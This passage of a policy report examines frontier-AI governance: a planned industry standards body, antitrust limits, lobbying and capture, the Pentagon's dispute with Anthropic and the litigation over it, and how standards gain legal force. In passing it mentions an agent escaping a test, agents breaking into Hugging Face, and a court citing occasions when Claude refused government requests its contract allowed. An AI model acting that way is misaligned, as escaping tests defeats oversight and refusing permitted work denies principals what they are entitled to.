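| **Who can revoke a verifier's licence or recognition** | Government Operations Agency | The state | Department of Commerce |
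| **Protection from lawsuits** | An audit is relevant but not conclusive | None mentioned in Newsom's announcement | None mentioned in Fathom's endorsement |
| **Emergency power over a model** | None | Immediate shutdown order | Restrictions when catastrophe is imminent |

The federal bill could also displace the state laws. Trahan's office says the bill would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). California's recommendations might then have little effect even if the Legislature adopted them.

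### How FINRA works

Industry bodies can also regulate their own members, and AI executives usually cite FINRA as the example to follow. It is a private nonprofit, but federal law requires almost every firm that sells securities to the American public to join it. Its money comes mainly from members' fees and partly from fines. Its board has more members from outside the industry than from within it.

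The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) asks the public for comments before it approves most changes to FINRA's rules. FINRA inspects firms and can fine, suspend or expel them. It can also bar an individual broker from the industry. Anyone it punishes can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court.

In 2024 a federal appeals court barred FINRA from expelling a brokerage, Alpine Securities, until the SEC had reviewed the case. The judges thought it was probably unconstitutional for a private body to put a firm out of business without government review.

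FINRA's record is mixed. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (2019), by the economists Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru, used FINRA's public disciplinary records to show that advisers with past misconduct were much more likely than average to offend again. Firms often dismissed them, but many soon found work at other firms, particularly ones where misconduct was already more common. FINRA could bar the worst offenders, but having that power clearly wasn't enough to prevent repeated misconduct. In 2009 a committee of FINRA's own board concluded that FINRA examiners had missed warnings about Allen Stanford's multibillion-dollar fraud.

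It is hard to say whether a government agency would have done better. The SEC missed Bernard Madoff's even larger fraud despite repeated tips. Outsiders could measure repeat misconduct only because FINRA publishes brokers' records, and no comparable body publishes such records for AI developers.

### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a FINRA for AI, a US-led organisation that would test the most powerful models before their release. It could be a partnership with government or a self-regulatory body. He expected industry to provide most of the money, because skilled staff and large-scale testing are expensive. *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 金融界, dates the proposal to 14 July 2026.

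The White House considered a public-private body and drafted an executive order, but the plan stalled. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia had publicly opposed new AI rules. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government got more involved, according to 李佳 in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*.

The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports that the three companies began their discussions before Amodei called for a slowdown on 12 September. OpenAI confirmed the talks three days later. On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies planned to go ahead without government oversight, hoped to launch by early 2027, and had tentatively named the body the Standards Authority for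 Frontier AI, or SAFA. These reports describe a plan and rely on unnamed sources, so SAFA's existence remains unconfirmed until the companies publish a charter or a list of members.

According to the reports, SAFA would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting incidents and set qualifications for auditors. It would also turn the companies' existing safety promises into specific practices. The working group had not decided whether SAFA should test models itself. CAISI, the federal testing body, already does some of this testing, but some members doubted it had the resources to keep up.

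Stan (2026) notes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that nobody has set out SAFA's enforcement powers. This is a major gap. FINRA can end a broker's career because the law makes membership compulsory. Without a similar law, SAFA could impose only the penalties its members had agreed to, and a member that disliked a decision could leave.

The companies already have a joint body, the Frontier Model Forum, which Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded in 2023 and Amazon and Meta joined later. It publishes safety advice and helps its members share information about threats, but it doesn't police its members. One person who has worked with the Forum doubts that another organisation would solve the problem, and said that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to people's fears by creating a new institution. SAFA could answer that criticism by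 publishing its members' failures and imposing penalties they would notice.

### A "DMV for AI"

David Sacks attacked Hassabis's proposal in August, when it still involved the government. A post on the partisan site Freedom Bunker quotes him as calling it a "DMV for AI", after the American motor vehicle offices known for their queues. He said "self-regulatory" was a "fig leaf" for a new agency that would test and approve models before release. He predicted "pure regulatory capture", and said that models would wait in line, as drugs and aircraft do, and that China would win.

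The later plan for SAFA avoids the first objection by leaving the government out, but SAFA would then lack the legal powers that make FINRA effective. Bill Gates also said in September that self-regulation isn't enough for AI.

Sacks is right that a required test can become a bottleneck. A deadline like the one OpenAI proposed for CAISI in June would prevent a long queue, but it would let untested models through whenever the testers were busy. A better remedy is to fund the testers properly and begin testing during training, so that most of it is finished before the planned release. The FRONTIER Act's verifiers would work roughly this way, because they would assess a company continuously.

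Anthropic responds to concerns about regulatory capture by pointing to exemptions for small developers in the bills it has supported. The FRONTIER Act's $5 billion threshold would exempt nearly every start-up from hiring a verifier. These exemptions are a weaker answer to the concern that leading companies will write standards to suit their own products.

### Developers of open models

That worry is strongest for developers of open models, whose weights anyone can download. Meta and many of these developers would probably fall outside SAFA's first round of evaluations, but SAFA's standards could still apply to them once their models passed a threshold that SAFA would set. They could then have to follow rules they had no part in writing. Aidan Gomez of Cohere has accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic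 and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

Even a standard that sounds sensible can favour closed models. California's experts want developers of large systems to show that they can shut a model down in an emergency. OpenAI can do this for a model that runs on computers it controls, but a developer that has released a model's weights can't switch off the copies on other people's machines. The requirement could therefore amount to a ban on powerful open models.

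Such a ban might be justified, because a dangerous model that nobody can recall should face a stricter test than one its maker can withdraw. But open models also let researchers inspect systems independently and give customers an alternative to the largest companies. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all sell access to closed models, so they shouldn't decide this trade-off for their competitors. Giving open-model developers seats on the drafting committee would help, although they have a commercial interest too. Weighing these risks and benefits is a political choice, which the government would make in Hadfield and Clark's scheme.

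Zuckerberg's objection is broader. He rejects any industry-wide coordination and thinks each company should make its own products safe, as ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports. This repeats the case for company discretion and has the same weakness, which is that a company that takes more care than its rivals can fall behind them.

### Antitrust law

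The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually allow rivals to write technical standards together, because customers benefit from products that are safe and compatible, but judges look closely at who took part and how. In the 1980s, a private association considered a proposal to allow plastic electrical conduit in its widely used safety code. Makers of steel conduit packed the meeting with new members, who voted the proposal down. The Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that the private standard-setting process did not protect the steel conduit makers from an antitrust claim. A SAFA standard that kept out open models could provoke a similar lawsuit, particularly if only closed-model companies had voted on it.

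A good motive doesn't excuse an agreement to limit competition. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, which the society had defended by arguing that cheap engineering could be dangerous. By that reasoning, AI companies could probably agree on how to test a model for hacking ability, but agreeing to delay their next models by three months would be much riskier legally, which is why Amodei asked for a waiver.

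Companies can share information about threats more easily, because the Cybersecurity Act of 2015 protects them from antitrust claims when they exchange information about vulnerabilities and incidents. ABA Banking Journal's *Proposed bill seeks to establish federal regulation of AI* (2026) reports that Obernolte and Trahan's draft of June 2026, from which the FRONTIER Act came, would have renewed the 2015 law. Its protection could cover a warning about an agent that had escaped from a test, but not an agreement to stop training.

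FINRA has more room to act because Congress put the SEC in charge of it, and courts often treat conduct that the SEC closely supervises as exempt from antitrust law. SAFA would have no such supervisor. Congress could give it one and allow specific kinds of cooperation under that agency's control, but this would bring back the government role that Sacks objected to.

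## Whether governments can be trusted with control

Nearly every alternative to company control, from licensed verifiers to nationalisation, gives officials some power over frontier AI. Supporters of company control and supporters of public control disagree most clearly about whether officials would use that power well. Some sceptics think governments lack the skill. Others expect the companies to capture governments, or fear that officials will use the power to punish people they dislike. The difference between these worries matters because more money and authority might fix an agency's lack of engineers but would make an abusive government more dangerous.

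### Skill

Three public bodies do much of the official work on testing frontier models.

| Body | Staff and money | Access to models |
|---|---|---|
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Congress allowed its predecessor up to $10 million in 2024 | OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in August 2024 to share new models before and after release, but no federal law requires it |
| UK AI Security Institute | More than 100 technical staff and about £66 million a year in 2025 | Companies give early access by agreement, and the institute has no legal right to it |
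| EU AI Office | More than 125 staff in 2025, spread over all its work on AI, and an initial budget of about €46.5 million | Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents and access to a model, and to fine a company that refuses |

These are small sums. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue each day was about $180 million, roughly twice the British institute's budget for a whole year. The institute has advertised technical jobs at up to about £145,000, less than half of what Anthropic has offered for some entry-level posts.

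Still, Britain has hired capable testers by paying more than the civil service normally does, and the European Union legally requires developers to give regulators access to their models. The United States, where most of the leading developers are, has done less on both.

A regulator needs enough skill to recognise a poor safety test, but not enough to build a frontier model. The shortage of skill is a good reason to give an agency money and access before giving it difficult decisions. Because a legislature can fix that shortage, it isn't much of a reason to leave those decisions with the companies permanently.

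### Capture

AI companies and their investors spent heavily on the 2026 US elections. The largest known fund is Leading the Future, a super PAC that aims to elect "pro-AI candidates". A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited amounts as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. Brookings notes that the fund began with $140 million, reportedly including $50 million from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and $50 million from Greg Brockman of OpenAI. In November 2025 it named as its first target Alex Bores, the state legislator who sponsored New York's RAISE Act. Targeting one legislator this way can influence others before anyone votes.

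Some of the money supports AI safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which backs candidates who favour them. Rank-and-file employees of the big AI companies organised the Guardrails Alliance, which collects small donations for the same cause. Brockman later co-wrote the OpenAI essay that proposed limits on superintelligence, so a donor to Leading the Future doesn't necessarily oppose every rule.

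Direct lobbying costs much less. OpenAI disclosed $1.76 million of federal lobbying in 2024, up from $260,000 the year before. Meta, which has many other interests in Washington, disclosed about $24 million.

Companies can also influence officials without spending anything. The White House's draft executive order on AI stalled after Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang objected in public. The government also draws its advisers from a small pool of experts, many of whom have ties to the companies. Paul Christiano, for example, sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and advises CAISI, which tests OpenAI's models. 李佳 reports that Christiano was also on a list of possible scientific advisers to SAFA, the companies' planned standards body, though the organisers had not yet approached everyone on the list. CAISI has good reason to want advice from a leading safety researcher like him, but a government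 that depends on such people needs strict rules about when they must recuse themselves.

Regulatory capture is an odd argument for company control, because lobbyists can usually do no worse than make a regulator as lenient as the company would have been alone. The important exception is that an agency under OpenAI's influence could forbid a rival to release a model, which OpenAI cannot do itself. The risk of capture is therefore a reason to be careful with licences that keep competitors out, but much less of a reason to oppose incident reports or inspections.

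### What the Pentagon asked for

Capture makes a government too friendly to companies, but people also fear that a government will abuse its power against companies that displease it, and that fear was tested in 2026. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the facts, most of them undisputed, in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

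American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. By January 2026, the terms for the Pentagon were looser than those for ordinary customers and allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. But they had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could not enforce these limits technically or see what the Pentagon typed into Claude. With the limits in place, the Pentagon gave the company a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million.

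That autumn the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, asked for a new clause allowing it to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Dario Amodei argued in emails that Claude wasn't reliable enough to be used in combat without human control, and that lawmakers had not anticipated what AI makes possible when they wrote existing surveillance law. On 9 January 2026 the secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services.

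Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. He said that if Anthropic refused, the Pentagon would declare it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the whole government. Alternatively, the Pentagon might use the Defense Production Act to force the company to supply Claude without the limits. Lin later pointed out that these threats contradict each other, because the first implies that Anthropic is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential to it.

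On 26 February, Amodei publicly refused to give the Pentagon the access it had asked for. He accepted that the military makes military decisions, but wrote that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree to the request. He had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

### The government's measures

On 27 February, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" on social media and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. The Pentagon and some other agencies would get six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with Anthropic, even work unrelated to defence.

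Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in a letter dated 3 March, which the company received the next day. He relied on two laws and sent a separate notice under each. His main justification was a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Amodei. Michael wrote that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation, and that it had become "increasingly hostile" in the press. On 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract, saying "I think we are very close here".

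Agencies began cutting off access to Claude within hours of the president's post. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic in alarm, and the company estimated that the measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

### Two courts

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March, because challenges under the two laws go to different courts. Judge Lin suspended the measures before her on 26 March. On 8 April, the appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the other designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the appeals judges weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against interfering in military procurement during an active conflict. The two courts also reached opposite final rulings.

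| | California district court, 27 August | Washington appeals court, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| **Winner** | Anthropic, on most claims | The Pentagon, by two votes to one |
| **Whom the law treats as a risk** | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may sabotage or otherwise manipulate it |
| **Why the government acted** | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
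| **Effect** | Blocks the government-wide ban and Hegseth's boycott order | Lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it |

Lin found that the government had violated Anthropic's right to free speech and had denied it a chance to respond. By then the government had backed away from the claim that Anthropic could interfere with a deployed Claude model, which doesn't change by itself and which Anthropic cannot alter or shut down. The government still argued that it could no longer trust Anthropic, largely because of what the company had told the press. Lin also noted that several agencies had since discussed or used Anthropic's Mythos model, which is hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage. But she stressed that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

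The Washington judges looked at how Anthropic trains Claude. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas as writing that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse work the contract allowed. He saw no reason to doubt the company's good intentions, but thought the law made them irrelevant. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the majority cited occasions when Claude had refused government requests, although Anthropic later resolved those problems.

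Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought the majority had stretched the word "manipulate" further than Congress intended, according to PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026). Republican presidents nominated all three judges, so the panel did not split by party.

The majority also excused the Pentagon for skipping the steps the law requires before a designation, on the grounds that a hearing "would not have affected" Hegseth's decision (quoted in The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, 2026). This argument is worrying because it makes a hearing less of a protection the more firmly an official has made up his mind.

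Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The government opposed this on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the rehearing because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, both rulings stand. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) advises contractors that they have to remove Claude from Pentagon work only if a contracting officer tells them to in writing.

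### Who was overriding whom

In Hegseth's view, a private firm tried to overrule an elected government. He accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* argues more calmly that decisions about war belong to officials who answer to the president and the people, and that a supplier able to withhold or limit an essential technology creates a risk even if it means well. Michael also claimed that Anthropic had wanted commanders to call the company in real time for permission to cross one of its limits. Amodei is not an elected official, and a commander in the middle of an operation can't wait for a company's permission.

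That reading would be much stronger if the Pentagon had had no other suppliers, but Hegseth told Amodei that he had many who had never raised such concerns. A supplier that declines to sell for a certain purpose, and offers to help its customer switch suppliers, has not vetoed anything. If every capable developer imposed the same limits, however, together they would be setting military policy.

The other reading is that the government punished a supplier for setting limits and defending them in public. On this reading, the size of the penalty matters more than the refusal. The Pentagon could have dropped the contract. Instead, Hegseth told every military contractor to stop doing business with Anthropic, which Lin called a "secondary boycott" that no law authorised. Anthropic now warns that the Washington ruling leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according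 to *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* (Varona, 2026).

The evidence better supports the second reading of the government-wide ban and the boycott. The first is more persuasive for the Pentagon's narrower decision to keep Claude out of its own systems, because a military needs to know that its tools will work. Neither side's position settles when the military may use AI to watch Americans or to kill without human control. A standard of "all lawful uses" restricts the military only as much as the law does, and much of the American policy on autonomous weapons is in a directive that the Pentagon can rewrite. Anthropic can likewise rewrite its usage policy, but Congress could bind both of them.

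### Altman's question

That weekend Sam Altman, whose company had just signed its own contract with the Pentagon, called for a debate. Open Forum's *Gods and demons* quotes him as asking whether "a democratically elected government or unelected private companies" should have more power over advanced AI. He added that it might be better if building human-level AI were a government project.

David Wroe of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute argues that a democratic state exists to serve all its people and answers to them, while a company first has to serve its customers and investors. He considers it defensible today for the Pentagon to want to decide how it uses what it buys, as long as civilians oversee the military. But he thinks AI will matter too much for governments to act only as customers and occasional regulators.

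Altman's question does not address how much any one official should be able to do alone. Congress, judges and cabinet secretaries all belong to an elected government, but they did not act together in February. Hegseth, a cabinet secretary, announced a boycott on social media that no law authorized, and a judge stopped him a month later.

### What citizens can do about it

The fact that governments can fail justifies company control only if companies fail less badly or the public can correct them more easily. In the United States, citizens have these remedies.

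| What citizens want | Against the government | Against a company |
|---|---|---|
| To remove or abandon whoever decides | Vote them out | Stop buying, or sell the shares |
| To challenge a decision | Sue under the Constitution or a statute | Sue for breach of contract, negligence or deception |
| To find out what happened | Freedom of information requests, congressional hearings, the press | The press, leaks, and whatever the law makes the company publish |

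**Elections and exit.** Elections are a slow and imprecise way to control AI policy. They come every two or four years, and a voter who dislikes a president's AI policy may like his tax policy. Exit, or leaving a company as a customer, is faster and more precise, since anyone can cancel a ChatGPT subscription today. But it only protects people from harm they suffer as customers. Cancelling would not have protected Hugging Face from OpenAI's agents, whereas voters can remove a government whose policies hurt them whether or not they use its services. Governments can also stop buying from a company, as the Pentagon could have done with Anthropic.

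The Constitution restrains the government in ways it doesn't restrain companies. Anthropic won in California under the First Amendment, but a user whom Anthropic banned for criticising it could not sue on that ground. But courts are slow, and they defer to the government on national security. Nine months after the first measures, Anthropic's case in Washington was still open. The company could afford to fight and still raise $81.3 billion in its stock market listing (Adevărul, *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, 2026). A start-up that lost its defence customers in March might have been bankrupt by the summer.

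An ordinary person under secret surveillance is worse off still, because they may be unable to prove that they are being watched. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a wiretapping programme because the plaintiffs couldn't show that the government had intercepted their calls or certainly would. AI surveillance would raise the same problem, and Anthropic's refusal did more to fill a gap in public protection here than for any other use.

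**Information and the press.** The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request federal records, with exemptions for classified material and trade secrets. It does not apply to companies, although it can cover some of what they send to an agency. Lawsuits can uncover more. Hegseth's officials showed Anthropic the memo behind its designation only after the company sued, and anyone can read long extracts from the memo in Lin's order. Journalists can investigate both governments and companies, but a company that keeps its tests private and settles its lawsuits can hide a lot from them.

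On paper, citizens have better remedies against a democratic government than against a company, which seriously weakens the argument that companies should have control because governments fail. But a government can also do more damage, because it can ban, fine and imprison. The remedies also work worst for secret military and intelligence uses, where abuse would be most dangerous. In a country without free elections or independent courts, citizens would not have better remedies against the government than against a company.

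Amodei asked Congress in November to give the government power to block dangerous models, even though the government's conduct had harmed his company. The February measures suggest what limits that power should have. The law should define the danger that justifies a block, and officials should have to give written reasons and hear the company first, except in an emergency. Anthropic's draft bill requires a federal judge's approval, which is easy to understand after February, even if the bill's definition of danger is too narrow. Congress should also keep the regulator separate from the agencies that buy AI, so that the Pentagon has no say in whether a company that turned down its contract may release a model.

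## How a technical standard is written and gains legal force

If a law lets officials block a dangerous model or fine a careless developer, someone must still decide how to test for danger and what counts as careless. A private standards body often does this. Its standards aren't binding on their own, but a law, a contract or a court can give them legal force. The public's chance to question a standard depends partly on which of these three makes it binding.

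### From proposal to publication

ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) write international standards for AI, and CEN and CENELEC write European ones. Their members are national standards bodies, such as DIN in Germany and BSI in Britain, so companies can't vote. But company employees sit on the national committees that decide how a country votes and join the working groups that write the drafts.

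Suppose DIN wants an international standard for testing whether an AI agent stays within its permissions. It submits a "new work item" proposal with a first draft or an outline. Under the common rules of ISO/IEC (2026), the proposal needs support from two-thirds of the voting "P-members", the national bodies that take an active part in the committee. If the committee has 17 or more P-members, at least five of those in favour must also nominate experts.

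The experts write a working draft. The committee sends it to the national bodies for comment, usually for eight weeks, and must respond to every comment. Several rounds may follow. At the enquiry stage, every national body has 12 weeks to comment and vote. The working group then revises the draft, and the national bodies have six weeks to vote on the final text. They can't change its technical content at that point, so any remaining comments wait for the next revision. ISO and IEC cancel a project that hasn't reached the final vote after 36 months, unless it gets an extension of up to a year.

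The European route is similar. Under CEN-CENELEC's *Internal Regulations Part 2* (2026), a draft goes through a 12-week public enquiry and an eight-week formal vote. The committee can skip the formal vote if the enquiry vote is positive and it accepts no technical changes. National bodies must then adopt the European standard, normally within six months, and withdraw any conflicting national standard. The responsible committee must review the standard at least every five years, and then confirm, revise or withdraw it. Five years is a long time in AI, given that ChatGPT did not yet exist in December 2021.

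### Consensus

Standards bodies aim for consensus, which they define as general agreement without "sustained opposition to substantial issues" from any important group with an interest in the standard. The drafters must also try to consider everyone's views and reconcile conflicting arguments. Unanimity, which CEN's *Enquiry/Formal Vote* defines as the absence of negative votes, is stricter. A simple majority requires only more votes for than against.

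Suppose 20 national bodies discuss DIN's draft. If 18 support it and two object to a definition but don't press the point, the bodies have reached consensus, though not unanimity. If 12 support it and eight keep objecting that the test misses the most dangerous behaviour, the draft has a majority but no consensus. The outcome is less clear if 19 support the draft and the one objector speaks for consumer groups in many countries. The objector would lose a vote heavily, but under the definition of consensus, the objection could still hold up the draft if consumers are an important part of the interests concerned.

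The committee's leaders decide which interests those are, case by case. They must try in good faith to resolve sustained opposition, but under ISO/IEC rules such opposition is "not akin to a right to veto". When the leaders doubt that they have consensus, a vote can settle the matter, by two-thirds at ISO and IEC and by a majority at CEN and CENELEC. Objectors can appeal. A minority therefore has a right to be heard, but its influence depends a good deal on the chair.

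### How a draft can win most votes and fail

For an ISO or IEC draft to pass the enquiry, and again to pass the final vote, at least two-thirds of the P-members' votes must be in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast may be against. Abstentions and negative votes without technical comments don't count.

Suppose 30 P-members vote on DIN's draft, 21 in favour and nine against. Seventy per cent support is enough for the first test, but 30% opposition is too much for the second, so the draft fails. National bodies that aren't P-members can also vote, and their votes count in the second test. If six of them voted in favour, the opposition would fall to nine of 36 votes, exactly a quarter, and the draft would pass.

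CEN requires support from 55% of the members voting, and the supporting members' countries must contain 65% of the population of all the countries voting. CENELEC requires a simple majority of members and 71% of weighted votes. Its weights follow population only loosely. Germany has 29 votes and Malta has three, although Germany has about 145 times as many people.

Suppose all 34 members vote on a European draft and only Germany, France, Italy and Spain oppose it. The table shows the result under each body's rules, first counting all members and then only those in the European Economic Area (EEA), which leaves out Britain, Türkiye, Switzerland, Serbia and North Macedonia.

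| Count | Members in favour | Weighted support | Weighted support needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEN, all members | 30 of 34 | 59% | 65% | Fails |
| CEN, EEA members | 25 of 29 | 43% | 65% | Fails |
| CENELEC, all members | 30 of 34 | 72% | 71% | Passes |
| CENELEC, EEA members | 25 of 29 | 66% | 71% | Fails |

The draft fails in CEN even though 88% of the members support it. In CENELEC, the result depends on who asked for the standard. CENELEC would adopt an ordinary standard based on the votes of all members. If the European Commission had requested the standard, CENELEC's technical board would discuss the conflicting results and, if it could not agree, the EEA members would decide by another weighted vote. CEN's *Voting policy* attributes the separate rules for requested standards to a 2022 EU regulation. Britain can therefore help write a standard for the EU's AI Act, but cannot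 block one that the EEA members want.

### Presumption of conformity

A European standard gains its strongest legal effect when the European Commission requests it to support a law. Once CEN or CENELEC has adopted the standard, the Commission reviews it and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal, according to the Commission's reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. A company that meets the standard is then presumed to meet the parts of the law that the standard covers, which is called a presumption of conformity, and an authority that disagrees has to show why.

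A company may ignore the standard and prove in some other way that it complies with the law, but this is often slower and riskier. The standard can also change who checks a product. Under the AI Act as passed in 2024, a maker of certain biometric systems can assess its own system if it has fully applied the harmonised standards. Otherwise, an outside body must assess it. A committee's wording can therefore affect whether anyone independent examines the system before it goes on sale.

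The Commission can refuse to cite a poor standard. If a member state or the European Parliament objects to one, the Commission can restrict or withdraw the citation. These are consequences in Bovens's terms, but they affect the standard rather than the people who wrote it.

### NIST's framework in American law

The United States has no close equivalent for AI. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, published a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. It groups a company's tasks under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. NIST consulted widely but decided on the text itself, without a vote of national bodies. The framework contains advice on managing risk but sets no pass mark for a model.

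State laws can give the framework some legal force. Under a Texas law that took effect in January 2026, a company has a defense if it finds a violation through its own review and substantially complies with NIST's guidance on generative AI or a comparable framework. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to describe how they incorporate national and international standards into their safety frameworks, but doesn't make any particular standard compulsory. A customer can also require a supplier by contract to follow the NIST framework, and sue if the supplier doesn't.

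The Texas law refers to the most recent version of NIST's guidance, so NIST can change the terms of the defence without a vote in the Texas legislature. This keeps the law up to date, but it gives power to whoever directs NIST. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan called for NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its framework.

### Standards as evidence of reasonable care

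Even when no statute or contract requires compliance, a standard can matter in a negligence case, where a court asks whether the defendant took reasonable care. Suppose a published standard required developers to cut off agents' internet access during hacking tests. If a developer ignored it and its agents broke into another company, the victim could use the standard as evidence of carelessness. A developer that had followed the standard could cite that in its defence.

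American courts usually treat such evidence as relevant but not conclusive. In a 1932 case, two tugboats without working radios lost their barges in a storm that radio reports would have warned them about. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but a federal appeals court still held the tugs' owner liable, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. By the same reasoning, AI companies could not protect themselves just by agreeing on a weak standard.

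Courts occasionally hold standards bodies responsible too. In 2000 an appeals court in Washington State upheld a verdict against a swimming pool trade association after a teenager was paralysed diving into a pool. The association's standard had allowed that type of diving board on that type of pool. Courts in other states have rejected similar claims.

### Two rulings on who may read and interpret a standard

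When a privately written standard has public legal effects, it can be unclear who may interpret it. In *James Elliott Construction v Irish Asphalt* (2016), a builder had used crushed stone from Irish Asphalt under a youth centre in Dublin. The stone contained pyrite, which swelled and cracked the building. The dispute involved a harmonised standard for such stone, and the Irish Supreme Court asked the EU Court of Justice whether the EU court had jurisdiction to interpret the standard, since a private body had written it.

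The Court decided that it did, holding that a harmonised standard forms part of EU law because the Commission requests it, monitors its development and publishes the reference that gives it legal effect. The committee that writes a standard is therefore not the final authority on its meaning. The Court also held that the presumption of conformity did not settle whether the stone was fit for purpose under the builder's contract, so a company that meets a harmonised standard can still lose a lawsuit.

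The second case concerned public access to standards. Standards bodies sell their standards, so people may have to pay to read rules that affect them. Two nonprofits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for four harmonised standards, three on toys and one on nickel. The Commission refused, citing copyright. In March 2024 the Court of Justice ruled for the nonprofits, because the public has an overriding interest in reading standards that form part of EU law. The court did not decide whether copyright can protect such standards.

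An accident victim, a journalist or a small company can now ask the Commission for a harmonised AI standard instead of buying it. It is much harder to find out how the committee arrived at the text, because the ruling concerned finished standards and, under CEN-CENELEC rules, working documents should not be available outside the bodies that cooperate in the work. An outsider may therefore be unable to see which proposals the drafters rejected. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) announced on 27 November that the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who can recommend changes but not order them, had asked for more openness.

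### The AI Act's late standards

The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems cover uses such as hiring, policing and critical infrastructure. The Act regulates frontier models separately, but a recruitment tool built on one could fall under the high-risk rules. These rules depend heavily on standards because the Act sets broad requirements, such as human oversight and accuracy, without specifying exactly how to meet them.

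In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to write the standards by April 2025. They gave the work to Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), which they had set up in 2021. Danish Standards runs its secretariat, and participants come from companies, universities and civil society in more than 20 countries. The EU published the Act only in July 2024, so the committee had the final law for about nine of the 23 months it was given. A new request in 2025 moved the deadline to August 2026.

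*Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), a presentation by the committee's secretary that the Council of the EU circulated, attributes the delay to the complexity of the subject and the time needed to build consensus. Many of the experts had also never drafted a standard before. These explanations are plausible, but they come from the committee whose work was late.

In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted two exceptional measures to make the standards available by the end of 2026, according to their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*. A small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish the six most delayed drafts, and the working groups would then see them "for information and final comments". If a draft passed its enquiry, the boards would skip the formal vote and leave the comments for the next version.

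Public enquiries remained open to everyone, as the two bodies stressed. But a draft is easier to influence while the experts are still writing it, and the new procedure gave more of that work to fewer people. It also made commenting less valuable. Under the normal rules, the committee can skip the formal vote only if it accepts no technical changes. Under the faster procedure, a consumer group could point out a serious gap in a draft, and the Commission could still cite the standard before the committee fixed the gap.

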